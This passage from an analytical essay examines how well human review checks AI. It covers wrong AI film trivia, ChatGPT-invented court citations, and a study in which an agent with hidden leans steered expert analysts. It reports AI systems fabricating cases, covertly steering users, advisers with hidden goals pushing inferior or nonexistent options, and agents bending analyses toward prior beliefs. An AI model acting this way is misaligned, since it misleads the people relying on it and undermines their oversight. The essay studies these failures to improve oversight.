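This is about 8 percent for ten actions and about 55 percent for a hundred. Most irreversible actions are harmless, and they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real figures will vary a lot. Given this calculation, it seems sensible for the agent to ask before the few steps that nobody can reverse, and for a person to review the rest afterwards. People might also read the prompts more carefully if there were fewer of them, although none of these studies tested that.

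Approval and interruption rates don't show how well either strategy works. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the dangerous-command test using a project participants cared about, have half of them supervise by watching, and measure how much damage each group prevented.

### Wrong answers about films

The testers could have approved the dangerous command without reading it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people had to type their own answers, so those who repeated the AI's wrong answer had presumably read it.

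The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, for advice. The researchers had chosen details that people seldom write about online, and the model got them wrong almost every time.

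In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank for 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the model. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Some people gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer.

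| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer: no AI | Declined to answer: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people who had AI were correct about a third as often as those without it (9.2 percent compared with 27.5). The wrong advice therefore replaced an answer that people would otherwise have got right on at least 18 questions in every 100.

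In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an inline suggestion does. The results were much the same as when people chose to ask for it. This suggests the results don't depend only on who asks, since people who ask for advice might be those who know least.

Only the second experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. With nothing at stake, it was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

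### What a small incentive can change

In the second experiment, people asked the model for advice slightly less often when they could lose money (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4), and more of their answers were correct, but they were no more willing to say "I don't know". The researchers had explained the payment rule only once, so in the next two experiments they displayed it with every question. People with AI then declined to answer 7 or 8 percent of the questions instead of 1 or 2 percent, which was still far below the rate among people without AI.

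Under this rule, answering pays only if a person has a better than even chance of being right. In the fourth experiment, people with AI and money at stake were correct 14 percent of the time, declined 7 percent and were wrong the remaining 79 percent. Their average result per question was:

10 cents × (0.14 − 0.79) = −6.5 cents

That is a loss of 39 cents over six questions, about as much as the 30 pence they got for taking part. People without AI were wrong 34 percent of the time and lost about 4 cents.

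Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice can't have been a sensible use of a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But participants didn't know this. When the researchers tried the questions on some leading models, the models were frequently correct on all but the hardest question. Someone used to those models had good reason to expect a correct answer about a well-known film. With a confidence of about 74 out of 100, they were also right to answer under the payment rule. Their mistake was to trust this model as much as more reliable ones.

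That makes the result less alarming about human judgement, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on human approval. Reviewers trust an assistant based on how well it usually performs, so their trust gives little protection in the unusual case where it is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether advice that was usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. They also didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, which would have been the most direct measure of checking.

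### Court cases that don't exist

Some people fail to check AI answers even when they have a lot to lose. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, two lawyers filed a document that cited at least six court decisions made up by ChatGPT. When the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined them and their firm $5,000.

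Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has a similar pattern, with 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents involving people representing themselves and 18 involving lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group is more likely to make errors, since nobody knows how many people in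 each group use AI.

A citation to a case that doesn't exist is unusually clear evidence that whoever filed it didn't check the source. It is weaker evidence that they didn't read their own document, since an invented case name looks just like a real one. In *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton*, a lawyer admitted using AI to draft a motion without verifying its legal citations (Charlotin), but may still have read every sentence of the motion.

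In some cases, text did go out unread. In *Garner v. Kadince*, in Utah, an unlicensed law clerk put a case invented by ChatGPT into a petition. Charlotin records that neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed the petition before the firm filed it. Both the clerk and the lawyers failed to check the work they relied on.

The list can't show how often people fail to check. It includes only invented citations that someone noticed, a judge wrote about and Charlotin found. It leaves out everyone who looked up a citation, saw that it was false and deleted it. No one knows how many documents people have filed with help from AI, so the failure rate is also unknown: the 2,334 cases would be about one in a thousand if there were 2.3 million such documents, and one in a hundred if there were 230,000.

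Trends in the list are hard to interpret for similar reasons. It contained an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In 2026 the quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 and then to 376. Charlotin mainly attributes the fall to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

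The fall may be smaller than it looks. The quarterly counts for 2026, including 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390. That leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the list had only about 712 when 2026 began. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, Charlotin must have found more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow too. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grew by a third, as the count for earlier years did, it would rise from 376 to about 500.

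Even a real fall in false citations wouldn't show that people had become more careful, because models might be inventing fewer cases. To measure how much people check, a court could draw filings at random, look up every citation, and ask the filers whether they had used AI and which of the cited decisions they had opened.

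## Expert analysts working with an agent that leans one way

An analyst can defensibly judge a farm programme by crops per hectare or by crops per dollar spent. The right choice can't be looked up, and it can determine whether the programme continues. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested who really makes such judgement calls when an expert works with an AI agent.

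According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In the study, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what, used Claude Code to analyse a fictional farm programme. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this.

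### Four choices and one threshold

The analysts advised Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for any member who wanted it. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

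Farms chose whether to enrol, so simply comparing enrolled farms with the rest could mislead. The analysts first had to make four methodological choices. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists both options for each. The figures below are made up to show how each choice alone can move an estimate across the board's threshold.

| Choice | Made-up facts | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
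|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare rises 6%, operating costs per hectare rise 4% | Yield per hectare: 6% | Yield per operating cost: 1.9% |
| How to compare farms | Productivity rises from 103 to 108 on enrolled farms and from 100 to 103 on the others | Levels adjustment: 4.9% | Difference-in-differences: 1.9% |
| Which farms to cover | The 40% of farms that enrolled gain 5%, and the others would gain 1% | Enrolled farms: 5% | Full membership: 2.6% |
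| How to weight farms | Small farms (90% of farms, half of the crop) gain 5%, and large ones gain nothing | Per farm: 4.5% | By production: 2.5% |

The comparison method is the most technical choice. Levels adjustment compares the two groups after the programme, allowing for known differences such as size and soil. It goes wrong if enrolled farms were already better in ways nobody measured. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed:

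(108 − 103) − (103 − 100) = 2

It removes any constant advantage the enrolled farms had, but it goes wrong if they would have improved faster anyway.

The other choices depend more on what the board cares about. Counting every farm equally makes sense for a cooperative where each member has a vote, and weighting by production makes sense if the aim is a bigger harvest. An estimate for the full membership answers the board's question about a rollout, but it requires guessing about farms that have never tried the service.

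### Following the agent's lean

The researchers used hidden instructions to make the agent lean one way. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent had to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The agent argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

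On the four methodological choices, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Both figures describe the same result, because 50 + 72/2 = 86.

Already having an opinion only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with a position they had taken, they switched 60 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent when it agreed (calculated from the reported difference of 53 percentage points). This comparison probably rests on few decisions. Fifty analysts made 200 methodological choices in total, and the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position on 77 percent of decisions. If that share also holds for the methodological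 choices, the analyst went first on at most about 46 of them.

On 39 percent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers think many analysts had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal people hear tends to pull their later judgements towards it.

The effect is far larger than the attitude shifts Jakesch and colleagues found among people writing about social media. But the analysts were choosing a method for a fictional client in an unfamiliar industry, and that choice is easier to influence than an opinion about everyday life.

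### How the leans reached the recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned a policy to favour in the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the policy it favoured, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The data are compatible with no effect and with one about twice as large.

The leans on the four methodological choices mattered much more. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only these leans to predict whether each analyst would recommend a rollout or an end to the service, leaving out unclear recommendations. The predictions were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

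Both results can be true because the estimate and the board's threshold largely settle the recommendation, so an agent that influences the estimate can determine the recommendation without arguing for it. In an extreme case, only the choice of outcome measure moves the estimate across the threshold, and every analyst recommends what her estimate implies. Analysts follow the agent's lean on that measure 86 percent of the time, so the coin flip that set this lean would predict 86 percent of the recommendations. The coin flip that set the agent's lean on the recommendation itself would predict nothing, because the estimate would already have settled what each analyst recommends.

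Some analysts may have been open to persuasion even at the end. Analysts were 23 points more likely to make a recommendation that clashed with their own estimate when the agent leaned toward that recommendation, but this result wasn't significant either (p = 0.11).

The 82 percent figure is less reliable than the 86 percent. If about 45 analysts gave a clear recommendation, the leans correctly predicted roughly ten more recommendations than guessing would. In a group that small, a formula with four inputs can beat guessing by luck, unless the researchers fit it to some analysts and test it on others. Still, the leans probably had some effect on the recommendation, because they strongly affected the methods, and the methods directly affect the estimate.

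### The analysts' own explanations

Afterwards, the analysts correctly remembered most of their decisions, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the researchers had set the agent's preferences, and analysts who followed all of the agent's preferences were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

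An analyst who leaves the agent out of her explanation may still know that it influenced her. Someone who is asked why she used difference-in-differences will naturally give a statistical reason, just as she wouldn't name the textbook that taught it to her. Repeating the agent's argument is also weak evidence that she got it from the agent, because there are only a few standard reasons for choosing that method and most experts know them. The nearly identical wording is better evidence. The researchers could measure the agent's influence more precisely by checking how often the same arguments appear in reports by analysts who chose the same option while their agent argued for the other one.

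The 52 percent may also have been partly right. The agent's direct influence on the recommendation was weak, so many analysts probably compared the estimate with the threshold themselves. They had less reason to think the estimate was their own. Writers who felt in control because they could reject any suggestion made a similar mistake by overlooking how the assistant had selected what they saw.

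People gave confident but incomplete accounts of their reasons long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as much as the undergraduates'. The undergraduates admitted its influence, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

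Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence. This is a problem for any journal or employer that depends on people to disclose their AI use. An analyst could truthfully report that Claude Code wrote her code but omit that it also chose her outcome measure, because she remembers choosing it herself.

### Was it a mistake to defer?

Since both options were defensible, an analyst who accepted the agent's choice made no error. She may have sensibly judged that choosing between two good methods wasn't worth ten minutes of a one-hour task. The researchers accept that these decisions have no correct answer, so the usual idea of overreliance, accepting wrong advice, doesn't apply. They argue that it makes little difference whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along, because either way the agent's randomly assigned preferences determined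 most of the analysis, and the analysts' own accounts often didn't reflect this.

I find that reply convincing for choices that depend on the client's values. A cooperative that hires an analyst is paying partly for her opinion on whether large farms should count for more than small ones, and the agent's opinion is a poor substitute if nobody knows it came from the agent. I find the reply less convincing for purely technical choices, which a busy expert might reasonably leave to a colleague.

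People can also follow an AI's hidden lean towards a clearly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote an inferior option raised the odds of participants preferring it by roughly five to eight times, and between 76 and 87 percent of participants still called them helpful. These participants weren't experts, though. The advisers could also deceive them, for example by recommending a product that didn't exist, whereas Claude Code had instructions to be honest.

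### A small study with a late registration

Fifty people are enough to establish the main result. Even if each analyst's four choices were so alike that they counted as one, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 50) ≈ 0.10

The true rate would then be somewhere between about 76 and 96 percent, far above 50.

However, the sample is too small to show which analysts resist the agent's influence. 凤凰网 reports that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced that influence. A comparison of the 25 most experienced analysts with the other 25 would have a margin of error of 10 to 19 points, depending on how similar each person's choices were to one another, so it could easily miss a moderate benefit of experience. The group also had fewer veterans than "experts" suggests, since nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or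 less.

A smaller study found signs that expertise helps. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work closely, but they finished less of it. These findings may not conflict with the farm study, because expertise helps people recognise invalid analyses and the agent in that study offered only valid ones.

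Another weakness is that Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, so early results could have influenced it. This matters little for the main finding. Suppose that the first 17 people followed every lean. For the overall rate to be 86 percent, the other 33 must still have followed about 79 percent:

(0.86 × 50 − 17) / 33 ≈ 0.79

The late registration is a bigger concern for the results that are borderline significant, because a small change in the analysis could change whether they count as significant. The researchers could address this by reporting the 33 later participants separately.

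The setting also favoured the agent. It had instructions to argue for one side, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who had advised farms for 20 years might have had firm views on how to measure yield. Experts in a familiar field don't always defer to AI. In DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026), 372 Danish family doctors estimated the risk that a patient had a urinary tract infection, and an AI diagnosis convinced them less than an equally informative rapid test. The doctors also knew which information came from AI, whereas an agent's preference for one method can look like part of its help.

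The agent favored certain options even without an assigned lean, choosing the same five in 91 percent of runs. The researchers didn't test whether it would argue for those options as persistently as for assigned ones, so the 86 percent figure may overestimate its influence in everyday use.

### The analysts who worked without AI

According to 凤凰网, 55 percent of the analyses that people did without AI had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. People working without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65.

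This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the coin flips decided which way the agent leaned, not who had one. People with and without an agent may have differed in skill, motivation or familiarity with modern tools. Chance is a less likely explanation. Even if the group with six flawed analyses had only 11 people, six would be far more than expected if they erred as rarely as the other group. A trial that randomly gave an agent to only half of the analysts would show how much of the gap the agent caused.

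The agent probably caused at least some of the improvement in accuracy, since current agents are good at catching coding mistakes. An analyst working alone might choose her own methods but apply them incorrectly, so a board that advised experts to avoid agents could make their conclusions more independent but less accurate.

### What a human check is worth

Organisations often treat an expert's signature as evidence that she reached the conclusion independently. The farm study is a reason to give that evidence less weight, even when the expert is conscientious. When people repeat an AI's wrong answer or approve a dangerous command, a more careful reviewer could catch the mistake. But a reviewer who searched one of these farm reports for errors would usually find none, because the agent influenced the report through a series of reasonable choices.

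Having several experts analyse the question helps only if their judgements are independent. Suppose that five teams use the same agent, that it prefers the same option every time, and that each team follows it 86 percent of the time. The chance that all five choose the same option is:

0.86⁵ + 0.14⁵ ≈ 0.47

If five teams each flipped a coin, the chance that all five would agree is about 0.06. Real experts share training and habits, so even without AI they would agree more often than that. But a reader who sees five matching analyses could easily mistake one agent's preference for five separate judgements. The researchers warn of this false consensus, according to 凤凰网.

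They are also concerned about AI safety research. Researchers who test a model have to decide which runs to exclude, how to score an ambiguous action and how much bad behaviour is too much. If they analyse the results with the same model or a close relative of it, its preferences could affect their conclusions about the tested model's safety without producing a false statement that someone could catch. An accidental preference for lenient scoring would be enough, even if the model weren't trying to protect itself. The farm study didn't involve safety research, where analysts may know the subject better and have more reason to distrust the model. But safety researchers also face many choices that the evidence doesn't settle, and the analysts in the farm study deferred to the agent on choices of that kind.

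### Asking for the user's view first

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest making decision points visible as they arise, and having agents either ask for the user's own view first or present the best argument for each option. They didn't test any of these remedies.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much it would help merely to have the user go first. If users always took a side before the agent spoke, the agent would agree with them about half the time, since its lean was random. In those cases, about 93 percent would stay on the agent's side. In the other half, 60 percent would switch to it:

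(0.93 + 0.60) / 2 ≈ 0.77

By this estimate, analysts would still follow the agent about 77 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent in the study. The estimate is rough because the people who took a side first chose to, and they probably held firmer views than most. Someone who had to give an opinion on the spot might give it up more easily. If the agent then presents arguments for only one side, it can undo most of the benefit of taking a side first.

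The opposite could also happen, if the agent adapts its analysis to the opinion it has heard. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned prior beliefs to AI agents analysing data. The agents tried various defensible analyses and tended to choose final ones that fitted those beliefs. The same paper cites two studies in which merely framing the question in one direction shifted agents' estimates only modestly, so the risk may depend on how strongly the user states her view.

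Questions also take up the user's time. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company trains Claude to pause over questions of preference that only the user can settle, but an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. The agent must also recognise that a choice is a matter of preference before it can ask, which is the harder problem. An agent that chooses the same options in 91 percent of runs may treat yield per hectare as the obvious measure and never ask. Analysts can protect themselves by noting which way they lean before they write a prompt, as KIberblick recommends.

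### Arguing both sides and fixing the method early

Having the agent present the best case for each option addresses the problem more directly, because it had influenced people by arguing for only one. This would also help analysts who have no opinion yet, since asking them to state one is not much use. But an agent can argue both sides and still make one case longer, clearer or more prominent. A hurried analyst may also just ask which option it recommends, and its usual preference would then still determine the choice. A fair trial would randomly vary the order of the two arguments and let analysts ask for a recommendation.

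Clients can also leave fewer decisions to be made during the analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested this on an agent working alone, GLM-5.2, which reached different conclusions depending on whether the task described an exposure as alcohol or as a vaccine. The gap between the two versions was 88 percentage points when the task left the method open. It fell to 72 when the task specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified measurements taken after the exposure, which could distort that estimate. More than half of the gap remained even then. In the farm study, the board could have decided whether large farms should count for more before anyone saw which answer favoured the service.

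Using agents from different developers might reduce false consensus between teams. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two coding agents that responded differently when told to look for the defensible analysis that best matched a hypothesis. One more often adopted a rule that counted either of two significant results as support, in 5 of 20 runs instead of 1 of 20. It didn't relax any significance threshold, so a reviewer who checked only the thresholds would have missed the change.

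Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to make each choice explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner also wants to be able to say how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 analyses, and an agent can run them all in little more time than it takes to run one. An analyst could then tell the Greenfields board that the service clears the threshold in, say, 11 of the 16, and that most of the failures come from measuring yield per operating cost. The board could decide whether costs matter that much. The agent's preferences could still affect which choices are on the list, so someone should draw up the list before the agent proposes a method.
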